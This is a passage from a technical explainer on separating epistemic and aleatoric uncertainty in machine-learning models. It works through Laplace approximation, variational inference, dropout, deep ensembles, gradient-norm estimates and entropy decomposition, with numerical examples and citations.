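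Most implementations simplify H by dropping the network's own second derivatives and keeping only products of first derivatives. This is the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. For Gaussian noise and a prior variance of one,

H = Σₙ J(xₙ)J(xₙ)ᵀ/σ² + I,

where J(x) lists how fast f(x) changes with each weight. At the peak (1, 1) of the two-weight network, J(1) is (1, 1). H then has 11 on its diagonal and 10 off it, which gives each weight a variance of 0.524 and the pair a covariance of −0.476.

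To estimate the variance of f(x), one could draw weights from this Gaussian and run the network with each draw. The alternative is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the peak,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ̂) + J(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂),

which has variance J(x)ᵀΣJ(x). This is the weight-space formula φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) again, with the slopes J(x) as features, so it gives the function-space variance directly and needs no draws. For the two-weight network the results are very different:

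| Method | Mean of f(1) | Variance of f(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.95 | 0.107 |
| Laplace, linearised | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| Laplace, weights drawn and run through the network | 0.52 | 0.596 |

Under the Gaussian, one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount. Raising w₁ to 2 and lowering w₂ to 0 is therefore quite plausible, but it makes f(1) equal 0, far from the measurement of 1.1. The true posterior bends along the ridge and gives such pairs low probability. In the linear approximation, the two changes cancel, so the prediction stays at 1.

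In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) explain the failure by noting that the Gauss-Newton curvature belongs to the linearised model, so predictions should come from that model too. On several classification data sets, linearised predictions beat sampled ones by a wide margin and matched or beat single networks and variational inference.

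H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. The least demanding approximation keeps only the diagonal, but in the example this raises the linearised variance from 0.095 to 0.182. A more accurate method keeps one block per layer and writes each block as a product of two small matrices. A third, the default in Daxberger and colleagues' software, treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The network is linear in those weights, so linearising adds no error, but this method ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers.

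With any of these shortcuts, the approximation covers only one peak of the posterior and depends on the prior variance. Daxberger and colleagues prefer to set that variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, estimated with the same Gaussian approximation.

### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. In the common "mean-field" version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian, with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. Training maximises

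E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is larger when networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. This quantity falls short of the log marginal likelihood by exactly KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)). The marginal likelihood doesn't depend on q, so maximising the quantity brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows.

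At each training step, the software draws a standard Gaussian number εᵢ for every weight, sets θᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢεᵢ, and adjusts mᵢ and sᵢ using the gradient. The method stores these two numbers for each weight instead of one. After training, drawing new weights takes almost no computation. Daxberger and colleagues add that the method requires considerable changes to the training procedure and is usually slower and less stable to optimise.

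Independence between weights is a strong restriction. For the straight line with measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3, the exact posterior has a negative covariance between intercept and slope. The best independent Gaussians have variances of 1/31 and 1/141, one divided by the diagonal entries of the posterior precision matrix. The variance of the line is then:

| x | Exact variance of f(x) | Mean-field variance of f(x) |
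|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 0.74 |

Mean-field inference nearly doubles the uncertainty in the middle of the data and understates it by a factor of more than three at x = 10. At x = 0, where there are no measurements, it gives the line the same uncertainty as the exact posterior does at x = 2. Approximating families that allow correlations between weights would correct these errors but require more computation.

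### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that sets each unit's output to zero with probability p and rescales the remaining units, with a new random choice at every step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, running the input through the network S times with different units dropped each time and taking the variance of the outputs. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout can be understood as a form of variational inference. The method became popular because it needs only one trained network, although that network must have been trained with dropout.

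In *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Osband objected that the spread of the outputs need not shrink as data accumulate. The constant room illustrates why. Suppose that 100 units contribute equally to the predicted temperature and p is 0.2. Each unit's contribution then has a variance of p/(1 − p), or 0.25, times its square, so a prediction of 20 °C has a variance of

100 × (20/100)² × 0.25 = 1.

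This formula does not depend on the number of readings. The dropout variance is 1 after either one reading or a hundred, while the true posterior variance falls from 0.8 to 0.01. If the analyst recorded the same temperature in kelvins, as 293 K, the dropout variance would be 215. If the network also had a constant term that dropout does not affect, training would put the whole temperature into that term, and the dropout variance would be zero from the first reading.

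Analysts can make the variance shrink by choosing a lower dropout rate for larger data sets, but the estimate then depends on how well they tune the rate.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data, each from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. The variance of their predictions at x estimates the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, but it requires no change to the training code, and its members can reach different peaks of the posterior.

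However, the members are not draws from the posterior. In the constant room, a network that minimises squared error on a single reading of 22 °C learns to predict 22 °C whatever its initialisation, so all members agree and their variance is zero, while the true epistemic variance is 0.8.

Jiménez and colleagues describe the missing part with the law of total variance. If D is the data set and γ the random choices made in training, the variance of the trained network's prediction is

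Var(f̂) = E_D[Var_γ(f̂)] + Var_D(E_γ[f̂]).

An ensemble estimates only the first term, because all its members are trained on the same data set. It doesn't capture the second term, which is how much the predictions would change with a new data set of the same size. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated data sets. They found that a ten-member ensemble underestimated the combined variance. Training each member on a random resample of the data should capture part of the second term, but these ensembles also underestimated the combined variance.

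Even the sum of the two terms omits errors that all the networks share. The simulated function had a region with rapid wiggles and almost no noise, and the regularised networks all smoothed over the wiggles in much the same way. Their predictions therefore agreed but were wrong, and their noise outputs absorbed the error.

### Networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty

Evidential methods train one network to output a distribution over possible predictive distributions, so that a single pass gives both kinds of uncertainty. In deep evidential regression, the network outputs a mean and three other numbers, ν, α and β. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is this divided by ν. But the likelihood of a measurement depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 9, β = 1.8 fit every measurement equally well, though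 the first splits a total variance of 2 into 1 aleatoric and 1 epistemic, and the second into 1.8 and 0.2. Which one training favours depends on the penalty added to the likelihood. As Young summarises their broader result, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman proved in 2022 that minimising a loss of this kind gives a network no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Jiménez and colleagues conclude from this and later work that evidential estimates depend closely on the penalty and are meaningful only relative to one another.

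### When every network learns the same answer

Young returns to the two-input example to prove that an ensemble's members can stop disagreeing while epistemic uncertainty remains. In the example, answers at X = 1 match the hidden bit J 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty at X = 1 stays at 0.368 nats no matter how many observations come from X = 0.

The networks in this result learn from many simulated data sets. Each data set has its own hidden bit and its own answer at X = 1, which the network must predict from the observations at X = 0. Since half of the answers are 1, the best possible prediction is 50%. Every well-trained member of the ensemble predicts this, so the members do not disagree. If the members were instead drawn from the posterior over J, half would predict 90% and half 10%, and the ensemble's mutual information would be the correct 0.368 nats.

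Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The estimate fell from 0.231 nats after very little training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. A larger ensemble doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any number of members.

The result applies to networks that learn to predict across many tasks, including models that learn from examples in a prompt. An ordinary deep ensemble instead trains on one data set. If that data set has no observations at X = 1, training may not determine the prediction there, and the ensemble's members can disagree.

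### Disagreement that comes from the starting weights

Young's second theorem shows what this disagreement measures when a model has more weights than data points and fits the data exactly. The simplest case is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with one noiseless measurement at the input (1, 0). The measurement determines w₁, but its error doesn't depend on w₂, so gradient descent never changes w₂. At the input (0, 1), each member therefore predicts its initial value of w₂.

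If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at (0, 1) is α². If the prior for the weights has standard deviation τ, the true posterior variance there is τ², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². When τ = 1, the correct variance is 1, but the ensemble gives 0.01 if α = 0.1 and 9 if α = 3. For linear models in general, the ensemble's variance at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x about which the training data give no information. In Young's test with 60 weights, 20 measurements and ensembles of 256 members, the formula's median error was 1.9%.

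The ensemble's uncertainty here is in the right directions but has the wrong scale. The scale comes from a setting that engineers choose to make training work well.

This suggests a remedy: draw each ensemble member's starting point from the prior and keep the member tied to it. Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer developed this idea in 2018 as randomised prior functions. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network, which serves as a draw from the prior, and a second network trained so that the sum fits the data.

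A version for the constant room recovers the exact answer. After one reading y, each member draws its own temperature f₀ from the prior (mean 20, variance 4) and its own copy of the reading, y′, with fresh noise of variance 1 added. It then chooses f to minimise

(f − y′)² + (f − f₀)²/4,

which gives f = 0.8y′ + 0.2f₀. The variance across members is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, the true posterior variance. The noise in the readings contributes 0.64 of this and the prior contributes 0.16. An ordinary ensemble has neither.

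The match is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise and only approximate for deep networks. The user also has to choose a sensible prior. Randomised priors would not help the ensembles in Young's first theorem, because training there leads to the same prediction from any starting point.

### Smaller estimates from larger networks

In 2024, Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath reported that estimates of epistemic uncertainty became small as networks grew, even with little training data. They called this effect an "epistemic uncertainty hole". One might expect the opposite, since a larger network has more weights to determine from the same data.

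*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation that Andreas Kirsch proposed in 2025 for low disagreement in ensembles of large networks. A large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones, so that most of the disagreement cancels inside each ensemble member. For example, if ten independent subnetworks each have a prediction variance of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.05. Kirsch found the expected drop in disagreement with wider networks and in ensembles whose members were themselves ensembles.

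Christensen and colleagues measured the effect with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million weights. As the networks grew, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%. Some of the decrease may be real, since the larger networks were more accurate and better at recognising images from classes they had not trained on. That would not explain why Fellaji and Pennerath got small estimates with little data.

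Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share again. Small ensembles underestimate disagreement on average, so Christensen and colleagues corrected for this bias in their comparison. They also show that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two estimates, and this especially restricts very confident networks. Larger ensembles reduce these problems but require more computation, and they cannot restore disagreement that has cancelled out inside each network.

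### Estimates from one gradient

Few people can afford to train several large language models, and the training data for a Laplace approximation are usually unavailable. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start from the linearised variance gᵀΣg, where g lists how fast the predicted probability changes with each weight. They then assume that all weights are uncorrelated and equally uncertain. Up to an unknown constant, the epistemic variance becomes

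gᵀg = ‖g‖²,

the squared length of the gradient. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to calculate it. On a question-answering benchmark this was 46 to 107 times faster than methods that generate several answers.

The assumption removes almost all information about where the training data were. For the straight line with measurements at 1, 2 and 3, the gradient with respect to the intercept and slope is (1, x), so the estimate is 1 + x². This is five times as high at x = 2 as at x = 0, although the exact variance is almost six times lower at x = 2.

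Grünefeld and colleagues argue that equal variances become more realistic in very large networks, where the data constrain only a small share of the directions in weight space. They also argue that estimating Σ from the wrong data can be worse than not estimating it. In a test on newsgroup posts about several topics, they calculated Σ from all the topics and used the resulting uncertainties as the reference. The gradient norm had a rank correlation of 0.979 with this reference, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for versions of Σ calculated from a single topic. Each single-topic version also underestimated the uncertainty on its own topic.

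The gradient norm's rank correlation with HMC ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 on small classification problems. The equal-variance assumption does not seem to explain the lowest score, since a Laplace approximation with a full Σ reached only 0.46 on the same problem. The assumption mattered more in nonlinear regression, where the gradient norm scored 0.81 and Laplace 0.97. On one classification problem, agreement with HMC was high for tiny networks, dropped for medium ones and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. The language models tested had at least a thousand times as many weights, too many for a comparison with HMC.

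Because of the unknown constant, people can use the gradient norm to rank inputs for one model, but not to compare models or to work out what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic. The norm was also weak on its own at detecting wrong answers from four language models, with an AUROC of 0.55 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.52, close to guessing, on factual trivia. A model can give a wrong fact with high confidence and little sensitivity to its weights.

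### Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If it behaves like a Bayesian model, its answer already averages over the possible values of an unknown θ that describes the task. But we can't sample these values, because the model never represents them explicitly.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, avoid the problem by adding an imaginary example to the prompt. They choose an extra input z, let the model generate possible answers u to it, and measure how uncertain the model still is about the real question after seeing each pair. Learning u cannot tell the model more about the real answer than learning θ itself would. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore at least the aleatoric uncertainty,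 and

total uncertainty − E_u[remaining uncertainty] ≤ epistemic uncertainty.

This lower bound can be loose, as in the constant room. After one reading, the predictive variance is 1.8, of which 0.8 is epistemic. An imagined second reading would reduce the predictive variance to 1.444, so the bound is 0.356, less than half the true epistemic variance. Ten imagined readings would raise the bound to 0.711. Jayasekera and colleagues use only one imaginary example at a time to save computation, and search for the z that gives the highest bound.

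Language models don't fully behave like Bayesian ones. Their answers can depend on the order of the examples, for instance, which would make no difference to a Bayesian model that treats the examples as interchangeable. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore average over shuffled prompts. They also discard any imagined example z that shifts the average prediction too far, since in a Bayesian model it should leave that average unchanged. Meeting these conditions is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but does not guarantee it.

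On simple artificial tasks, the estimate was lowest near the examples in the prompt and fell as the number of examples grew. Jayasekera and colleagues also had a language model choose repeatedly among five buttons with different chances of a reward, trying the more uncertain ones more often. When the best button gave a reward 80% of the time and the others 60%, and exploration was at the lower of two settings, using the epistemic variance instead of the total variance cut the average loss per choice in the worst runs from 0.199 to 0.092. The total variance includes the randomness of the rewards, which does not shrink with more presses.

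The results for recognising unfamiliar questions were less consistent. The epistemic estimate separated familiar from unfamiliar questions better than total uncertainty did in four of six pairings of question-answering data sets, but it scored below chance in three of the six.

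## Combining the two when the outcome is a number

In the constant room, the variance of the next reading was the variance of the temperature plus the variance of the error, because the two were independent. This argument does not apply to a neural network that outputs its own noise variance, because that variance depends on uncertain weights. The law of total variance covers both cases.

### The law of total variance

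Let θ stand for every unknown in the model except the noise in the next observation. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, θ is the function f, and in a neural network it is the weights. For a given θ, the observation y at some input has mean m(θ) and variance v(θ).

A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. For a given θ, the average of y² is therefore v(θ) + m(θ)². Averaging this over the posterior gives

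E[y²] = E[v(θ)] + E[m(θ)²].

The average of y is E[m(θ)], and subtracting its square leaves

Var(y) = E[v(θ)] + E[m(θ)²] − (E[m(θ)])² = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ]).

The first term is the aleatoric variance, the scatter that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the plausible values of θ. The second is the epistemic variance, which measures how much the mean prediction varies across those values. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) use these names in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. The derivation requires a finite variance but not Gaussian distributions.

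For a Gaussian process with fixed noise, m is f(x) and v is σ² whatever the function is. The rule then reduces to

Var(y) = Var(f(x)) + σ²,

where Var(f(x)) is the posterior variance of the function. If the noise variance changes with the input, σ² becomes the average of σ²(x) over its posterior.

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic only if θ includes everything unknown. In the earlier example with two possible length-scales, the function at x = 3 had a variance of 1.126, so a reading with noise of variance 0.1 has a variance of 1.226. If θ contains only the length-scale, the first term is 0.933 and the second is 0.293. The sum is still right, but the first term now includes the uncertainty about the function under each length-scale, so calling it aleatoric would overstate the noise variance by a factor of nine.

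### An ensemble of three networks

Suppose three networks predict means of 2.0, 2.6 and 2.9 for the same input, with noise variances of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The aleatoric variance is the average of the noise variances, 0.25. The average of the means is 2.5, and their squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.16. The epistemic variance is the average of these squared distances, 0.14. The predictive variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, 0.39. Kendall and Gal use the same calculation for networks sampled with dropout.

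Dividing by three assumes that these networks are the only candidates and are equally probable. If they are a sample from a larger posterior, dividing by two corrects for the small sample, as in the earlier formula for V(x). This gives an epistemic variance of 0.21 and a total variance of 0.46. With fifty networks, the two methods would give epistemic variances that differ by only 2%.

The total variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, but standard deviations don't add this way. Here the aleatoric standard deviation is 0.50 and the epistemic one is 0.37, which sum to 0.87, but the correct total is the square root of 0.39, or 0.62. Depeweg and colleagues suggest reporting square roots because variances are in squared units, which are hard to interpret. But shares of the total only make sense for variances. The epistemic share of the variance is 36%, while the aleatoric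 and epistemic standard deviations are 80% and 60% of the total standard deviation, which add up to more than 100%.

This also means that removing the smaller part has little effect. If unlimited data removed all the epistemic variance, the standard deviation of the next observation would fall only from 0.62 to 0.50.

### The band for the function and the interval for a reading

GPflow's *Basic Usage with GPR*, a tutorial for a Gaussian process library, fits a model to 12 points. At x = 0.5, the function and a new reading have the same predicted mean, 4.28. The variance is 0.306 for the function and 0.546 for a new reading, and the difference, 0.240, is the fitted noise variance. The 95% interval is 3.20 to 5.36 for the function and 2.83 to 5.73 for a new reading.

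Whether to use the band for f or the interval for y depends on the question, as with the thermometer. For a bottling machine, f could be the average fill at a given setting and y the fill of one bottle. An engineer who wants the average to be half a litre needs the band for f, and a customer who will buy one bottle needs the interval for y.

People sometimes check a model by counting how many data points lie inside a plotted band. This works for the interval for y, which should contain about 95% of new readings. The band for f should contain fewer. It would contain about 86% of new readings at x = 0.5 in GPflow's example, and only about 15% in the constant room after a hundred readings. This share approaches zero as data accumulate, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

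Gaussian process software returns uncertainty about the function separately from uncertainty about a new observation. In GPflow, `predict_f` gives the mean and variance of the function, and `predict_y` gives those of an observation. In GPyTorch, the trained model gives the distribution of f, and applying the likelihood adds the noise. TensorFlow's documentation also treats the noise as a separate, final step. In PyMC's *GP Marginal* example, predictions leave out the noise unless the user sets `pred_noise=True`. Plot labels can be ambiguous. GPyTorch's tutorial labels the shaded region for new observations "Confidence", while GPflow's plot shows a "95% confidence" region for the function and another for observations.

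### Choosing the next measurement

An experimenter who wants to learn the function should not simply measure where the predictive variance is highest, because the readings there may just be noisy. Epistemic variance is a better guide, but noise still affects how much a reading teaches. If the function at an input has variance V and the noise variance there is σ², one reading reduces V by V²/(V + σ²). For three possible inputs:

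| Input | Variance of f | Noise variance | Predictive variance | Reduction in the variance of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.30 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 0.030 |

The predictive variance is highest at B, where a reading would be almost useless. The function is most uncertain at C, but a reading at A reduces the function's variance more. If the noise were the same everywhere, the inputs would rank in the same order in the function, prediction and reduction columns, so the choice of criterion would not matter.

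Depeweg and colleagues choose the input with the highest mutual information between the weights and the new observation, which takes the noise into account. In a Gaussian model with known noise, the mutual information depends only on V/σ², which is 4 at A, 0.025 at B and 0.11 at C.

They tested the criterion on three artificial problems. In the first, the noise varied with the input and most of the 750 data points lay in three clusters. The epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps between clusters, but the total uncertainty did not reveal the gaps. In the second, the noise distribution had two peaks. The third was a simulated system that sends an agent back to the start when it crosses one edge. The epistemic uncertainty was highest near that edge rather than where data were scarcest, because the jump makes the motion harder to learn.

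Each method then chose 150 batches of new data. The scores are log-likelihoods on test data, and higher is better:

| Problem | Network, chosen by epistemic uncertainty | Network, chosen by total uncertainty | Gaussian process, chosen by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Noise with two peaks | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Simulated system | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

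The first two columns use the same kind of model, so comparing them shows the effect of how the data were chosen. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty did better on two problems. The choice of measure made little difference on the second problem because the two measures rose and fell together. The Gaussian process assumed constant Gaussian noise, so separating the uncertainties would not have changed its choices. Its low scores reflect that assumption more than how it chose its data.

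### Predicting several readings

As in the constant room, the noise partly cancels when people average several new readings at one input, but an error in f does not. The size of the effect depends on the covariance between readings, which follows a rule like the one for variance:

Cov(y₁, y₂) = E[Cov(y₁, y₂ | θ)] + Cov(E[y₁ | θ], E[y₂ | θ]).

If the noise is independent, the first term is zero. If both readings are at the same input, both have mean m(θ), so the second term is Var(m(θ)). The epistemic variance at an input is therefore the covariance between two readings there.

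The variance of an average of n readings is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². With the three networks' numbers, this is

[n × 0.39 + n(n − 1) × 0.14] / n² = 0.14 + 0.25/n.

For 25 readings it is 0.14 + 0.01, or 0.15. An analyst who mistook the whole 0.39 for independent noise would calculate much smaller values:

| New readings in the average | Variance of the average | Variance if all 0.39 were independent noise |
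|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.078 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.143 | 0.004 |

These are forecasts made before any of the new readings arrive.

The dependence between events that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn about is the same covariance, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, the probability of failure averaged 2.2%, with a standard deviation 2.17 times that average. Suppose two structures share those uncertain parameters and would fail independently if the parameters were known. The probability that both fail is the average of the squared failure probability, 0.022² × (1 + 2.17²), or about 0.28%. Multiplying the two structures' average failure probabilities gives only 0.05%.

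### Readings at different inputs

To find the variance of an average of readings at different inputs, we need the covariances of f between those inputs. GPflow's example gives them for x = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The variances of f are 0.173, 0.306 and 0.114, and the covariances are 0.180 between the first two inputs, 0.128 between the last two and 0.040 between the first and last. The average of three new readings, one at each input, has a variance of 0.223. Ignoring the covariances would give 0.146.

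An error shared by two predictions makes their average less certain but cancels in their difference. The mean prediction is 0.52 higher at x = 0.5 than at x = 0.3. The difference f(0.5) − f(0.3) has a variance of 0.306 + 0.173 − 2 × 0.180, or about 0.118, so the probability that the function is higher at 0.5 is 93%. Ignoring the covariance of 0.180 would give a variance of 0.479 and a probability of 77%.

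Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference* notes that people typically use only the variances, not these covariances. GPflow returns only the variances by default because they are faster to compute.

### Forecasters who agree on every single reading

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two forecasters who differ only in their joint predictions. The first is sure that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. The second thinks the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. With heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, both give the next toss a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. This variance is all aleatoric for the first forecaster and all epistemic for the second. The share of heads in a hundred tosses has a variance of 0.0022 for the first and 0.222 for the second.

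The difference can change a decision. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a recommender system must suggest two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The user has a 50% chance of liking each of films 1 and 2, and a 62% chance of liking each of films 3 and 4. Choosing by each film's probability alone favours films 3 and 4, but there is a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither. Film 1 suits one type almost perfectly and film 2 suits the other, so the user will almost always like at least one of them.

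Scoring predictions one at a time can't show whether a model has wrongly divided its uncertainty between epistemic and aleatoric. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) therefore scores methods on ten predictions jointly, and finds that the methods clearly differ in quality. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding a component for epistemic uncertainty to an image classifier barely changed the quality of its individual predictions.

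Epistemic uncertainty can also be estimated from pairs of responses to the same input. With the three networks' numbers, if the first reading is 1 above its mean, the best straight-line prediction of the second rises by 0.14/0.39, or 0.36. If the function were known, the first reading would not change the prediction of the second. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses this idea to train a network on such pairs. The network gives a variance at each input but no joint distribution across inputs, so it could supply the 0.14 for the 25 readings but not the covariances in GPflow's example.

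*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) derives a related result without a prior. Among inputs for which a model makes the same prediction, the covariance between two responses to the same input equals the variance of the true means. The paper suggests predicting the first response, then the second given the first, because having a network output the correlation directly is less practical, especially if the noise is not Gaussian. Either approach requires training data with two responses per input, which many data sets lack.

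### When the noise variance is unknown

So far the noise variance σ² has been either fixed or an output of the network. It can also have a posterior distribution. The convenient choice for Gaussian noise is the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to (σ²)^(−a−1) exp(−b/σ²). Its mean is b/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1.

Suppose that for a given σ² the function at x has variance σ²V, where V depends on the inputs and the prior. A new reading is then Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + V). Averaging over σ² gives a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and a squared scale of (b/a)(1 + V). *Linear regression*, a textbook section, derives the version for several predictions at once. With θ now standing for both f and σ², the law of total variance gives

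aleatoric variance = b/(a − 1)

epistemic variance = Vb/(a − 1).

If five readings from the constant room have squared deviations from their average that add up to 4, and the prior carries almost no information about the temperature or the noise, then a = 2, b = 2 and V = 1/5. The aleatoric variance is 2, the epistemic variance is 0.4 and the predictive variance is 2.4.

The usual estimate of the noise variance from these readings is 4/4 = 1, half the aleatoric variance. The posterior mean of σ² is higher because five readings leave large values plausible, with a 95% range from 0.36 to 8.3. With 101 readings and the same estimate of 1, the aleatoric variance would be 1.02. A model's estimate of "irreducible" uncertainty can therefore shrink as data arrive, because uncertainty about σ² falls in the aleatoric term under the law of total variance. The epistemic term includes only uncertainty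 about the mean. If several networks agreed on the mean but predicted very different noise variances, their epistemic variance would be zero, even though more data could show which was right.

The variance also no longer determines the rest of the distribution. For a Gaussian, the mean and variance fix every interval. A Student-t distribution has a third number, the degrees of freedom, which controls its tails. In the example there are four, and the intervals extend this far on either side of the mean:

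| Interval | Student-t | Gaussian with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| 95% | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 99% | 5.04 | 3.99 |
| 99.9% | 9.43 | 5.10 |

The 95% intervals happen to agree, but a reading more than four standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about 1 in 200 under the Student-t and 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian. *The Conjugate Prior for the Normal Distribution*, a set of lecture notes, describes the averaging as an integral that "smears" the Gaussian into a distribution with heavier tails. The Student-t mixes narrow Gaussians, which come from small values of σ², with wide ones, which come from large values. The narrow ones make its centre sharper, and the wide ones account for almost all the extreme readings.

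With only three readings and the same prior, there are two degrees of freedom and both variances are infinite. The 95% interval still exists, so it is better to report that.

The average of many new readings still has Student-t tails rather than Gaussian ones, because all the readings share the same unknown σ². For 25 new readings, the average has a variance of 2 × (1/5 + 1/25), or 0.48, and follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

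### Predictions with more than one peak

An ensemble's predictive distribution is also a mixture, with one Gaussian for each network. For the three networks above, the mixture is close to a single Gaussian. A Gaussian with mean 2.5 and variance 0.39 has a 95% interval from 1.28 to 3.72, and the mixture has 95.6% of its probability in that interval.

If the networks' predictions differ by much more than the noise, the mixture can have several peaks, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. Suppose one network predicts 0 and another predicts 10, each with a noise variance of 1. The mixture has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26, of which 1 is aleatoric and 25 is epistemic. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put a probability of 16% on values between 4 and 6. Under the mixture the probability is about 0.003%, since nearly all outcomes lie near 0 or 10.

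The same two peaks can come from noise alone. In the second problem that Depeweg and colleagues studied, y is 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. At x = 0 the outcomes again lie around 0 and 10, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 26. Someone who knew this process perfectly would still make the same prediction, so all 26 is aleatoric. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the shape of the predictive distribution.

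Ordinary networks with a mean and a variance output can't represent noise of this kind. Depeweg and colleagues add a random input z, so that

y = f(x, z; W) + ε,

where W is the weights and each observation has its own z, drawn from a Gaussian. The random input represents unobserved influences on the outcome, and the network can turn it into noise of almost any shape. In the example, positive values of z could select the sine and negative values the cosine.

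To split the variance, an analyst draws a set of weights and holds them fixed while drawing many values of z from its prior. The mean of the outputs is the mean prediction for those weights, and the variance of the outputs plus the variance of ε is the aleatoric variance. The analyst repeats this for many sets of weights. The average of the variances is then the aleatoric part of the total, and the variance of the mean predictions is the epistemic part. If the analyst instead drew new weights and a new z each time and called the whole spread of f epistemic, the effect of z would be counted as lack of knowledge.

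The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how well the training method separates z from W. Depeweg and colleagues found that their preferred method gave a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while standard variational inference did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field training also divided the uncertainty inaccurately, even though it reproduced the training data well.

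## Combining the two when the outcome is a category

A regression model needs a mean and a noise variance for each input, and either can change without the other. A classifier has no separate noise parameter, because the class probabilities determine how much the labels vary. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog. If cat counts as 1 and dog as 0, the label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and an entropy of 0.611 nats.

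Learning about the function therefore also changes the estimate of the noise. When a classifier revises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9, its aleatoric uncertainty falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. In the constant room, by contrast, the thermometer's error variance stayed at 1 however precisely the model estimated the temperature.

A single set of class probabilities, like the forecaster's chance of rain, does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second-order distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible set of class probabilities. A Bayesian posterior provides such a distribution, and the members of an ensemble approximate one.

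### Splitting the entropy

Let p_θ(y) be the probability of label y under parameters θ, and let p̄(y) be its average over the posterior. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄). Since p̄ is an average, the averaging can move outside the sum:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y) = −E[Σ p_θ(y) log p̄(y)].

Replacing −log p̄(y) with −log p_θ(y) + log(p_θ(y)/p̄(y)) then gives

H(p̄) = E[−Σ p_θ(y) log p_θ(y)] + E[Σ p_θ(y) log(p_θ(y)/p̄(y))].

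The first term is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the individual predictions and their average. It equals the mutual information between the label and θ, and measures epistemic uncertainty. In words,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

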